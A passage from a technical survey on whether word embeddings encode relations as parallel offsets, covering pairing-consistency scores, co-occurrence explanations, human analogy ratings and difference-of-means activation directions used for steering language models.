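concentration = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} oᵢ · oⱼ

where N is the number of pairs. The 50 pairs of a BATS relation give 1,225 different cosines to average. The score is 1 if all offsets point the same way and about 0 if they point in random directions. As the derivation shows, a gap between two groups is enough to make it positive.

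Some researchers instead report the average cosine between each offset and the mean direction of all the offsets. This average is always larger than the concentration because each offset is part of the mean it is compared with. Fournier and colleagues show that it equals the square root of 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × concentration. With 50 pairs, it is 0.14 when the concentration is 0 and 0.56 when the concentration is 0.295. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, use this measure but warn that undesirable arrangements of the vectors can also score highly on it. For example, if every country had the same vector and every capital had another, the measure would be 1, even though the vectors could not show that *France* goes with *Paris* rather than with another capital.

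Computing the pairing consistency score takes five steps:

1. Compute the cosines between all the offsets of the correct pairs.
2. Keep the first words where they are and reassign the second words at random, avoiding the correct pairs. *France* might get *Beijing*.
3. Compute the cosines between all the offsets of these shuffled pairs.
4. Compute the AUROC, with the cosines from step 1 as the positive cases and those from step 3 as the negative cases.
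5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 different shuffles and average the 50 results.

A score of 0.85 means that two correct offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones in 85% of random comparisons. At 0.5 the matching makes no difference, and below 0.5 the correct offsets are less parallel than the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the same words on each side and therefore the same gap δ, so the gap alone can't raise the score above 0.5.

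### Results for word2vec

Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to the Google News vectors. They also built several kinds of artificial relation, with ten random versions of each. Some paired the first words of one BATS relation with the second words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. Others replaced the first or the second words with random words from the vocabulary. All rows except the last give offset concentration.

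| Pairs | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correct | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| same relation, shuffled | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| second words from another relation, same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| second words from another relation, other type | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
| random first words | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |
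| random second words | .063 | .060 | .137 | .059 |
| **Pairing consistency, correct pairs** | **.851** | **.679** | **.559** | **.539** |

When both words were random, the concentration was .000, so parallel offsets don't arise from chance alone. All the other artificial relations had positive concentration, and in three of the four relation types, at least one artificial relation had more parallel offsets than the real relations. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched categories may lie further apart than matched ones. This agrees with the formula, in which a larger gap δ raises the cosine however the words are paired. Offsets can also be parallel when only one group of words is coherent. With random first words, the offsets still all lead to the region of the second words, and for encyclopedic relations this produced a concentration of .204, slightly above the .198 of the correct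 pairs.

Encyclopedic relations, such as those between countries and capitals, do worst in the comparison with shuffled pairs. Shuffling reduces their concentration only from .198 to .170, so about 86% of it remains when the pairs are wrong, compared with 38% for inflectional relations. On the standard analogy test, word2vec is slightly more accurate on encyclopedic relations than on derivational ones (19.8% against 15.8%), but pairing consistency is much higher for derivational relations (.679 against .559). Fournier and colleagues think the grouping of words probably inflated the analogy scores on encyclopedic relations.

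However, the low encyclopedic consistency may be partly due to the questions. If a shuffle pairs *snow* with *sugar*'s answer, *white*, the "wrong" pair is correct. Relations in which several first words share an answer will therefore tend to score closer to 0.5 unless the shuffling procedure excludes such pairs.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how much of their deviations the two words of a pair share. E‖v − u‖²/‖δ‖² equals 1/c − 1, where c is the concentration. For inflectional relations this is 2.4 for correct pairs and 8.0 for shuffled ones, which implies that the two words share about 70% of their deviations. The same calculation gives 48% for derivational, 17% for encyclopedic and 52% for lexicographic relations. These values are rough because each concentration is an average over ten quite different relations, but they suggest that the low scores have different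 causes. *Cat* and *feline* may share much of their deviations, but there is hardly any gap between the group of first words and the group of second words, so the offsets have almost no common direction. Countries and capitals are clearly separated as groups, but the two words of each pair share much less of their deviations.

An offset that only leads to the right group can still be useful in the analogy test. Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, treats each question as a guessing game and measures the help from each hint in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Guessing one word out of 400,000 without help takes 18.6 bits. The first hint is that the answer is close to b, and the second is the offset. He estimates the number of remaining candidates from the rank of the correct word among the neighbours of the predicted point.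 For GloVe vectors on BATS he finds:

| Type | Bits from closeness to b | Bits from the offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| inflectional | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| derivational | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| encyclopedic | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| lexicographic | 11.4 | −1.0 |

The offset contributes little compared with closeness, and for lexicographic relations it doubles the number of candidates instead of reducing it. It helps most with encyclopedic relations, where the correct pairing adds little to how parallel the offsets are. That makes sense if the offset mainly narrows the search to words of the right group. Montalvão's model of the test works similarly. In a vocabulary split evenly between first and second words, the offset identifies which half to search, which is worth one bit. The measured average across his two test sets was about 1.6 bits.

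### Six sets of vectors compared

If pairing consistency and the analogy test measured the same thing, they would rank embeddings in the same order. Fournier and colleagues compared six embeddings, including word2vec and GloVe. Two others draw on more than running text. Dict2vec uses dictionary definitions, and Numberbatch uses ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. The last two are the static vectors that BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, look up for each token before the first layer. Each cell gives accuracy on the standard test, followed by pairing consistency.

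| Vectors | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 68.6% / .851 | 15.8% / .679 | 19.8% / .559 | 6.3% / .539 |
| GloVe | 64.5% / .860 | 16.7% / .710 | 28.1% / .623 | 8.0% / .550 |
| dict2vec | 50.3% / .700 | 12.7% / .630 | 16.2% / .628 | 3.0% / .534 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% / .924 | 6.0% / .805 | 5.6% / .674 | 0.4% / .552 |
| BERT tokens | 56.8% / .821 | 28.8% / .632 | 4.1% / .569 | 0.2% / .517 |
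| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9% / .651 | 35.9% / .732 | 1.4% / .513 | 0.3% / .508 |

Numberbatch has the highest consistency in all four columns, although its accuracy on the standard test is mediocre to very low. On inflectional relations it gets barely half as many answers right as word2vec, but its correct offsets stand out much more clearly from shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues note that its high consistency fits the evaluations published by its makers better than its accuracy does. They don't explain the low accuracy. The added database may pull synonyms and other related words very close together, which would put more competing words near the point where the sum lands. The offsets themselves are not weak, because when question words are allowed as answers, Numberbatch gets 22.6% of the inflectional questions right, compared with 9.9% for word2vec.

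Regularities of this kind also appear in the token vectors of the two language models, which were not designed to produce word embeddings. BERT's token vectors score close to word2vec's on inflectional relations. GPT-2's do poorly on most relations, but on derivational ones they have the highest accuracy of all and the second-highest consistency. On encyclopedic and lexicographic relations, their consistency is barely above chance. These results do not cover activations in later layers.

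Ri and colleagues later trained three embeddings on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and measured an overall pairing consistency on BATS of .667 for GloVe, .675 for skip-gram and .677 for their own method. The four types in the table average .686 for GloVe and .657 for word2vec, so the effect is about the same size with other training text. Ri and colleagues' method scored 8% higher than skip-gram on similarity to the mean offset (.469 to .433), but its pairing consistency was almost the same. Training can evidently make offsets more parallel without making correct pairs easier to tell from wrong ones.

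### What raises pairing consistency

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, report that offsets of the same relation are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than offsets of unmatched pairs. From this they conclude that embeddings encode regularities as directions "above and beyond vector similarity". The derivation suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

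In the formula, correct and shuffled pairs differ only in E[u · v], the within-pair similarity that remains after subtracting the group averages. If it is zero, the correct offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones. As it grows, the correct offsets become shorter, so the shared δ makes up a larger part of each and the cosine rises. A gap between groups and similarity within pairs, the two confounds of the standard test, are therefore together enough to produce a score above 0.5. This would explain why consistency rose with within-pair similarity in Fournier and colleagues' data.

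Some of this is expected, since a parallelogram needs similar pairs. If the offset were perfectly constant, v would equal u and all cosines would be 1. A constant offset is the same for every country, so the information that distinguishes *Paris* from *Beijing* has to come from the vector for *France*. In the illustration with half-shared deviations, the average squared distance from a country to its own capital is 3, and to any other capital 5. Adding δ reduces both by the same amount, to 2 and 4, and the shared deviation is what makes the country's own capital closer than the others.

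*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) studies a model in which the gap and the shared deviations arise together. Each word is a combination of eight attributes, each +1 or −1, as if *queen* were royal, female and so on. Two words form a pair if they differ in exactly one attribute. If we use the attribute values as vectors, the words with +1 on the chosen attribute form one group and those with −1 the other. The gap has a squared length of 4, and each word's deviation has a squared length of 7. Matched pairs have identical deviations, so their offsets are perfectly parallel. The offsets of randomly matched pairs still have a typical cosine of 4/(4 + 14), or 0.22. Parallel offsets among shuffled pairs are therefore not evidence against a relation. The attributes create the groups in this model, so subtracting everything due to grouping would remove the relation's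 direction.

The model also helps to answer Schluter, who concludes that analogies in ordinary embeddings arise more or less by chance because training only groups similar words. Training also depends on which words occur near each word in the text. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the similarities within their group unchanged on average, but *Dane* presumably occurs near some of the same words as *Danish*, such as *Copenhagen*, so the swap would make the predictions for both *Dane* and *Frenchman* worse.

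Ri and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the text itself, before any training. For each pair of words, they listed how much more often every word in the vocabulary occurs near one than near the other. They then computed the cosine between the lists for two pairs, which was clearly higher for correct BATS pairs than for shuffled or random ones. Some individual values are hard to interpret: the cosine between *fall* : *rise* and *under* : *over* was 1.000, while the cosine between *monkey* : *infant* and *fox* : *cub* was only 0.0001. Very common neighbours such as *the* may dominate lists of this kind. But shuffled pairs contain the same words, so common neighbours alone can't explain the overall difference. Matched words evidently share contexts that mismatched words don't.

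However, the contexts that paired words share need not come from the relation. Suppose an embedding distinguished European from Asian places but did not distinguish *Paris* from *Rome*. *France* and *Paris* would still share their European part, and most shuffles would pair some countries with capitals on the wrong continent, so pairing consistency would rise above 0.5. Word frequency could have a similar effect if well-known countries tend to have well-known capitals and the vectors reflect how common a word is. Shuffling only within a continent, or only among words of similar frequency, would be a harder test. Fournier and colleagues shuffle across the whole relation, so their score shows that the correct matching matters but not which shared property is responsible.

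The score also doesn't measure how large the difference between the average cosines is. It is an AUROC, so it depends on how much the two sets of cosines overlap, and they overlap less when the deviations spread over more dimensions. For example, if the average cosines are again 0.33 and 0.20 and the deviations are normally distributed, pairing consistency is about 0.97 when the deviations spread evenly over 300 dimensions. With 50 dimensions it is below 0.8, although the average cosines are practically the same. Comparing two embeddings by this score alone can therefore be misleading if one uses its dimensions more evenly.

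Small departures from 0.5 also need care because each offset enters 49 of the 1,225 cosines, so a few unusual pairs can influence much of the comparison. GloVe's lexicographic relations have a consistency of .550 but an average concentration of only .004. For most practical purposes they have no common direction, and adding the average offset of such a relation to a new word would not move it in any meaningful direction.

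## Other evidence that word vectors encode relations as offsets

Some researchers reject the claim behind the arithmetic analogy test because of the test's weaknesses. Contessi, Fosci and Psaila (2025) argue in *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings* that word embeddings don't encode relations as offsets at all. They distrusted hand-made test sets, so they generated new word pairs with WordNet (a dictionary database) and several software libraries. They then ran the test on a version of the Google News vectors reduced to about 300,000 words.

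| Relation | Example | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capitals | Norway–Oslo | 78.8% | 28.6% |
| comparatives | tall–taller | 81.4% | 11.4% |
| plurals of animals | cat–cats | 83.1% | 9.4% |
| man–woman | actor–actress | 39.3% | 10.4% |
| opposites | hot–cold | 12.1% | 2.0% |

The scores in the right-hand column are slightly too high, because Contessi and colleagues also combined each pair with itself, as in *cats* − *cat* + *cat*. For the 50 pairs of opposites, these trivial questions make up 2% of the total, which would account for the whole score in that category.

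Contessi and colleagues report numbers similar to earlier results, but their conclusion is stronger than those numbers justify. They think that excluding the question words often produces the right answer by chance, but 83% accuracy in a vocabulary of 300,000 words is too high for chance and can be explained by the closeness of words like *cat* and *cats*. They also assert that the offset from *train* to *trains* points in a very different direction from the offset from *dog* to *dogs*, but they report no cosines between offsets to compare with the 0.30 that Fournier and colleagues measured for inflectional relations. Finally, they argue that *king* minus *man* would have to mean something like "person with absolute power", and that an embedding has no vector for a concept without a word, but an offset doesn't have to match the vector of any word.

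A poor score on this test is therefore weak evidence against the claim.

### Learning a relation from many pairs

The standard test takes its offset from a single pair of words, so the offset reflects every other difference between them as well as the relation being tested. For example, *queen* is also the name of a band, so it occurs in many contexts where *king* doesn't. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried two methods that learn from a list of pairs instead.

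The simpler one, 3CosAvg, adds the list's average offset to b and takes the nearest word. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to individual pairs. In the previous section's illustration with half-shared deviations, adding a single offset to a country gives a point at squared distance 4 from the correct capital and 6 from a wrong one. With the average of 48 offsets, these squared distances fall to about 2 and 4, which makes the correct capital easier to distinguish from a wrong one.

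The other method, LRCos, doesn't use an offset. It asks which word belongs to the same class as the known answers and is also close to b:

score of x = P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

The probability comes from logistic regression, a classifier that separates positive from negative examples with a flat boundary. For capitals, the positive examples are the capitals on the list, and the negative examples are the countries plus an equal number of random words. Suppose the classifier gives every capital in the toy vocabulary a probability of 0.9 and every country 0.05. For *China*, the scores are then 0.81 for *Beijing*, 0.13 for *Paris* and 0.05 for *China* itself.

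If the classifier were trained with only random words as negative examples, it might well classify countries as capitals too, since they resemble capitals more than most words do. *China* would then be chosen if its probability exceeded 0.81. Including the countries as negatives largely prevents this, as the exclusion rule does in the standard test. The number of random words made no significant difference in pilot tests.

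Drozd and colleagues held out two BATS pairs at a time and learned from the other 48. The table gives their results for skip-gram vectors.

| Method | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3CosAdd (one pair) | 61.0% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 9.1% |
| 3CosAvg | 69.8% | 15.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| LRCos | 87.2% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 15.4% |

LRCos isn't always the best method. With GloVe vectors, 3CosAvg did better than LRCos on encyclopedic relations (44.8% against 40.6%), and on the Google set LRCos answered fewer questions correctly than the standard method (73.7% against 79.6%). But LRCos's gain on derivational relations is large, and Drozd and colleagues conclude that an embedding can contain information about a relation that the standard test doesn't detect.

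This conclusion is sound, but the information need not be a constant offset. Neither method uses how the pairs on the list are matched. The average offset equals the average of the second words minus the average of the first words, so it stays the same if we shuffle the pairs. The classifier in LRCos is trained only on which words are capitals. Only the closeness of the two words can single out *Paris* for *France*. High accuracy with LRCos therefore supports the claim that the two classes lie apart, and shows that b* tends to be the member of its class closest to b.

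3CosAvg comes closer to testing the offset claim because it adds the same offset to every word. In the table, it scores only about five points higher on average than 3CosAdd, which uses a single pair, so noise in individual offsets explains some of 3CosAdd's failures but probably not most of them.

The errors fit this account of LRCos. Drozd and colleagues classified the wrong answers for vectors they built by compressing a table of word counts. Given *ask* : *asks*, LRCos completed *happen* with *realizes*, which has the right form but is the wrong verb. Such partly correct answers rose from 7% with 3CosAdd to 18% with LRCos for third-person verbs, and from 14% to 28% for verbs with *re-*. LRCos also helped less with lexicographic relations, where there is often no class to recognise. The BATS synonyms include verbs (*scream*–*cry*), nouns (*car*–*automobile*) and adjectives (*loyal*–*faithful*).

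### Classifying the offsets themselves

A more direct approach is to test whether a learning method can sort the offsets by relation. Vylomova and colleagues (2015) used two such methods in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*. Spectral clustering groups similar offsets without using relation labels. A support vector machine learns a boundary between relations from labelled examples and can then assign a new pair to a relation, for example *cart* and *wheel* to whole–part.

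Good results on either task would show that offsets contain information about relations, but they wouldn't show that the information concerns the match between two words. A linear classifier gives an offset the score

w · (b* − b) = w · b* − w · b

where w is a list of learned weights. Each word contributes separately to the score. If we shuffle the second words, the sum over all pairs doesn't change, so correct and mismatched pairs have exactly the same average score. In the toy vocabulary, the weights (0, 0, 1) give a score of 2 to *France*–*Paris* and to *France*–*Beijing* alike. A classifier with these weights could tell country–capital pairs from singular–plural pairs and still not know which capital belongs to France. Clustering has a similar weakness, because all offsets from countries to capitals contain the same gap between the groups.

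Negative examples change what the classifier has to learn. It can choose among several real relations by recognising word classes, and it can easily reject negatives made of random words the same way. This doesn't work for mismatched pairs such as *France*–*Beijing*, which a linear classifier also can't separate from correct pairs by average score. A classifier with a curved boundary can do better, for example by using the length of the offset, since matched words that share their deviations have shorter offsets. But then it is partly using within-pair similarity again.

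Vylomova and colleagues mention a related result by Roller and Erk, who studied classifiers for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as *dog* implies *animal*). When a classifier received the two word vectors side by side, it overwhelmingly learned to detect phrases like "such as" and "including", which help identify words that are typically categories or members of categories. Recognising a typical category and a typical member is presumably easier than checking that the member belongs to that category.

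### Explanations from co-occurrence statistics

Another reason to believe in offsets would be an explanation of how training produces them. Most such explanations start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a neighbour c occurs near a word w with how often it occurs overall:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a neighbour. In the usual form of training, the ideal solution makes the dot product of w's word vector and c's neighbour vector equal to their PMI minus a constant. A word vector is therefore roughly a compressed list of PMI values, and if the lists for four words form a parallelogram, their vectors should approximately form one too. This happens if, for every neighbour c,

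p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

The table gives invented values of p(c | w)/p(c), which is how many times more often than usual the neighbour c occurs near the word w. The last column is the value the equation requires for *queen*, which is the value for *king* times the value for *woman*, divided by the value for *man*.

| Neighbour | man | woman | king | queen | queen, by the equation |
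| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| beard | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| dowager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 1 |

The equation holds for *throne*, whose frequency near a word depends only on royalty, and for *beard*, whose frequency depends only on sex. It fails for *dowager*, which is common near *queen* because a queen is both royal and female.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) offers a proof along these lines. According to *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, the proof requires the ratios to be exactly equal and the embedding to keep all the information in the PMI table. Real embeddings meet neither condition exactly.

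Another objection, a geometrical one from *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019), is that opposite sides of equal length don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. If you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, its sides keep their lengths but are no longer parallel. The proof therefore works only if the four words lie in one plane, which Fournier and Dunbar consider unlikely because real offsets are only weakly parallel. In a later version, Ethayarajh and colleagues state some assumptions explicitly and revise parts of the proof, but their empirical results are unchanged.

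Allen and Hospedales wanted to explain why the ratios should be similar in the first place. Their answer is paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same neighbours occur around them, so {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*queen*, *man*} if passages that contain both words of one set have the same neighbours as passages that contain both words of the other. For each neighbour c, the paraphrase error is

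log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)]

They prove that the PMI list for *queen* equals the list for *king*, minus the list for *man*, plus the list for *woman*, plus the paraphrase error and some dependence errors. The dependence errors arise because the words within a set don't occur independently, and they cancel if the dependence is similar in both sets. If the paraphrase error is also small, the four lists form an approximate parallelogram.

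The proof doesn't work in reverse, because four vectors can form a parallelogram without any paraphrase. This can happen because, as Allen and Hospedales note, large errors can cancel one another or disappear when training compresses the PMI lists into a few hundred dimensions.

Fournier and Dunbar tested whether the paraphrases exist. They trained skip-gram vectors on 100 million characters of Wikipedia with a context window of five words. In that text, only 16% of the word sets that the theory needs for BATS appeared together within such a window. The vectors still performed about as well as expected on BATS.

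For the sets that did occur, they ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by paraphrase error. If paraphrase explained the analogies, the pair that completes the analogy should rank near the top, but its median rank was about 1.6 million for regular plurals and 2.1 million for capitals. The dependence errors were larger than the paraphrase error, with a combined length of 749 for capitals compared with 124.

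This is a small amount of text for estimating how often three words occur together, so some of the measured paraphrase error is probably noise. Still, the vectors came from the same text, and skip-gram trains on only a word and one neighbour at a time. The three-word probabilities also cancel when we add up the errors in Allen and Hospedales's equation, which leaves only quantities that involve two words. The equation is correct, but Fournier and Dunbar give good reasons to doubt that the total error is small because of paraphrase.

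The attribute model in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* explains the equal ratios without paraphrase. It assumes that each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting a given neighbour by its own factor, whatever the word's other attributes are. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = f₁(i, j) + f₂(i, j) + … + f_d(i, j)

where each term depends only on the values of one attribute in the two words. Changing *king* to *queen* then alters the same term, by the same amount, as changing *man* to *woman*. *Throne* and *beard* behave like this in the table, and *dowager* doesn't. Embeddings built from PMI contain exact parallelograms in this model, however strong or weak each attribute is. Embeddings built from the ratios without the logarithm do so only approximately and under narrow conditions. The logarithm also gave better accuracy with counts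 from Wikipedia.

The model also explains a finding by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues that analogies persist even if the two words of a pair never appear together in the training text. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 combinations of a word and a neighbour. Only 256 of these combinations, or 0.4%, join two words that differ in sex alone. Deleting them removes very little information about sex, because the other neighbours still carry it. Deleting the corresponding counts from the Wikipedia data hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence that the step from *king* to *queen* doesn't depend on the two words occurring near each other.

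In the model with twelve attributes, analogies also remained accurate after 85% of the words were removed and random noise was added to the counts. The paper shows less about how closely real words follow the assumption, because its test on Wikipedia is another nearest-word test with the same confounds. Words with several meanings, such as *bank*, don't fit a single list of attributes. Some relations also fit the model badly. If *Paris* were *France* with "country" changed to "city", nothing would distinguish it from *Lyon*.

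Ri and colleagues argue that training with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of words that occur together and pushes others apart, is sufficient to make offsets parallel. Together with the attribute model, this makes it plausible that ordinary training produces offsets with a common direction. But a sufficient condition doesn't determine how parallel the offsets in a given embedding are, so we still have to measure that.

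### Human judgments of analogies

In 1973, long before word2vec, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram. They placed concepts such as *rat*, *pig* and *goat* as points in a space with few dimensions. If people's answers or preferences follow parallelograms in a word embedding, that is some evidence that its offsets correspond to relations as people understand them.

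Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) tested this on more than 26,000 answers that people gave to 846 word analogies. The parallelogram rule predicted the most common answers fairly well, but simple similarity accounted better for the full range of answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used GloVe vectors to rank about 2.2 million words by each of three rules. The table shows the share of answers that fell within the top 0.1%, or about 2,200 words.

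| Rule | Human answers | Language models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| closeness to b + a* − a | 78% | 86% |
| closeness to b | 84% | 89% |
| closeness to b or a*, depending on which is closer to a | 80% | 85% |

Overall, closeness to b alone did best for both people and the models. The parallelogram did better only near the top of the list, over roughly the first 33 words for people and the first 80 for the models. People's answers therefore give little reason to prefer the parallelogram as a general account of how people complete analogies.

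But the answers that people produce may differ from those they consider good. Liu and colleagues asked 390 people to rate completed analogies from 1 to 7 by how similar the two relations were. For each problem, they took the models' answers and people's answers, and compared the difference in their ratings with the difference in how parallel their GloVe offsets were. Controlling for closeness to b and word frequency, the standardised coefficient was 0.205, so an increase of one standard deviation in the parallelism difference went with an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the rating difference. Closeness to b had a small negative coefficient (−0.097).

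The models' answers received slightly higher ratings on average, by at most 0.18 points, largely because people gave many uncommon, weaker answers. The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. The link between parallel offsets and ratings remained, with a coefficient of 0.189.

Petersen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier experiments. People prefer analogies with similar relations, but surface similarity affects which analogies they retrieve from memory. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since one concerns producing an answer and the other judging it. However, closeness to b also predicted the language models' answers, and Liu and colleagues doubt that time pressure or mental effort can explain this in models. They suggest that good answers usually resemble b anyway, as *queen* resembles *king*.

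The ratings are better evidence for offsets than the answers, because the analysis controls for the similarity that inflates scores on the standard test. But the effect is modest. Across individual analogies, ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with how parallel the offsets were, which accounts for less than 4% of the variance in ratings.

Word classes could also explain part of this result. For *novice* : *inexperience* :: *child* : ?, raters preferred the models' answer, *immaturity*, to people's most common answer, *youth*. *Immaturity* expresses the same relation, but like *inexperience*, it also names a shortcoming. An offset that only led towards words for shortcomings would favour *immaturity* too. A harder test would compare answers of the same class, such as *Beijing* and *Rome* for *China*.

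Liu and colleagues also trained a transformation of the GloVe vectors to make analogies fit parallelograms better, leaving out the word pairs they later used for testing. The parallelogram rule's first guess then matched a human answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%. The correlation between ratings and how parallel the offsets were rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. The transformation may have made word classes more distinct as well as relations more consistent, so the improved guesses don't show whether people respond to word classes or to relations.

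All these parallelograms are in GloVe, and the language models only supplied answers. Liu and colleagues separately checked the activations of the four models with public weights, at every fourth layer. Parallel offsets in GloVe predicted ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, compared with 0.033 to 0.094 for offsets between the models' activations for single words. The coefficients were even lower when the models read the words as part of the analogy. A model can evidently give answers that fit GloVe's parallelograms without having equally clear parallelograms in its own activations.

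## How difference directions are computed from activations

The usual way to find a concept direction is to subtract the average activation of one class of texts from that of another, which gives an average offset between texts rather than between words.

### The basic recipe

1. Choose a contrast set, which consists of the two classes of texts (for example, true and false statements).
2. Choose a layer, or repeat the calculation at every layer and compare the results.
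3. Choose the token whose activation will represent the text, or a rule for pooling the activations of several tokens.
4. Average the activations of each class.
5. Subtract the negative average from the positive one.
6. Score a new text by projecting its activation onto the result.

Write h(x) for the activation of text x. With N positive and M negative texts, the difference of means is

δ = (1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σⱼ h(xⱼ⁻)

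*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives this general form of the formula, which allows the classes to have different sizes. The score of a new text is the dot product h(x) · δ. A threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores turns the score into a classifier, but computing AUROC doesn't require a threshold.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used this method to look for a direction for logical validity. Their contrast set came from 1,280 syllogisms about terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. They asked a model whether each syllogism was valid and recorded each layer's activation at the last token before the answer. They then sorted the syllogisms by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones, to study what the model treats as valid. This choice matters because Qwen2.5-32B, one of their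 main models, judged only about 82% of the test syllogisms correctly.

Other researchers average activations over a whole text. In *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), two language models wrote stories for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, such as hardiness and helplessness. Each side of a pair has 1,000 stories, in five languages and ten genres. Scherbakov and colleagues drop the first 50 tokens of each story and average the remaining activations within the story before averaging across stories, so long stories count no more than short ones. They score a token in a new text by the cosine between its activation and δ, so an activation vector doesn't score highly just because it is long. They developed the method from earlier work on "emotion vectors" by Sofroniew and colleagues and "persona vectors" (directions for character traits) by Chen and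 colleagues.

A difference direction depends on its negative class as much as on its positive class. Contrasting honesty with lying would give a different vector from contrasting honesty with tact. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) give a language model agent a tool that computes a difference of means from any activations the agent retrieves from a database of 26 million. The agent can use the zero vector as the negative class. This contrasts the concept with ordinary text, because Balasubramanian and Feizi first subtract the database average from every activation.

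### Why shuffling the pairs changes nothing

Activation Addition, the earliest version of the method for steering language models, uses the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, so it is as noisy as an offset from a single word pair. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduces this noise by averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs.

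Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with answer A for yes and B for no. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter for the behaviour under study and once by the other letter, so the two prompts differ in one token. Panickssery and colleagues record the activation at that letter and average the differences:

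δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

In tests of every layer in two Llama 2 models, steering had the strongest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one.

Although the formula subtracts within pairs, the result doesn't depend on them. A sum of differences is a difference of sums, so

(1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)] = (1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ⁻)

Shuffling the negative texts only changes the order of the terms in the last sum. The same identity, with a*ᵢ and aᵢ in place of the texts, explains why the matching doesn't affect 3CosAvg, which adds an average word offset. In the toy vocabulary, the correct offsets, (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 2), are nearly parallel, while the shuffled offsets, (−3, 4, 2) and (4, −4, 2), are not. Both sets average to (0.5, 0, 2).

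The vector δ is the gap between two groups, which is also what made shuffled word offsets parallel. Averaging removes the deviations of individual texts, and how the texts are paired affects only those deviations. A difference-of-means direction therefore can't by itself distinguish a change that all pairs share from two separate clusters.

Writing the texts in pairs helps cancel out confounding variables because it balances the classes. Every question appears once in each class, so its own contribution enters both averages equally, even after shuffling. Panickssery and colleagues instead attribute the cancellation to everything except the answer staying the same within a pair. They also found that activations always separate by answer letter. This difference needs separate balancing, and it cancels only if the target behaviour is labelled A about as often as B.

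### Other ways to compute a direction

Some related methods do depend on the pairing. Write dᵢ for the difference h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) in pair i. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, divide each difference by its length before adding:

direction ∝ Σᵢ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

This method, called SAND, treats the normalised differences as random samples scattered around one true direction. Under that assumption, their sum is the best estimate of the direction. Normalising divides each difference by its length, which depends on the matching, so the matching can change the result, though not necessarily by much. In the toy vocabulary, SAND gives (0.23, 0, 0.97) for the correct pairs and (0.15, 0.11, 0.98) for the shuffled ones, and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.99.

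The main method in *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses principal component analysis. The researchers prompt the model to consider how much of a concept, such as happiness, a text contains, and end the prompt where the model would state the amount. They record the activation at the last token, compute the differences in activation between pairs of texts, and normalise them to get vectors dᵢ. They then take the first principal component, the unit vector p that maximises Σᵢ (p · dᵢ)².

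Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean of the data. If every difference ran from negative to positive, this would remove the direction the researchers wanted, because the mean of the dᵢ is δ. For behaviours such as lying, they therefore reverse the sign of every other difference, which brings the mean close to zero. The average of the squares is then
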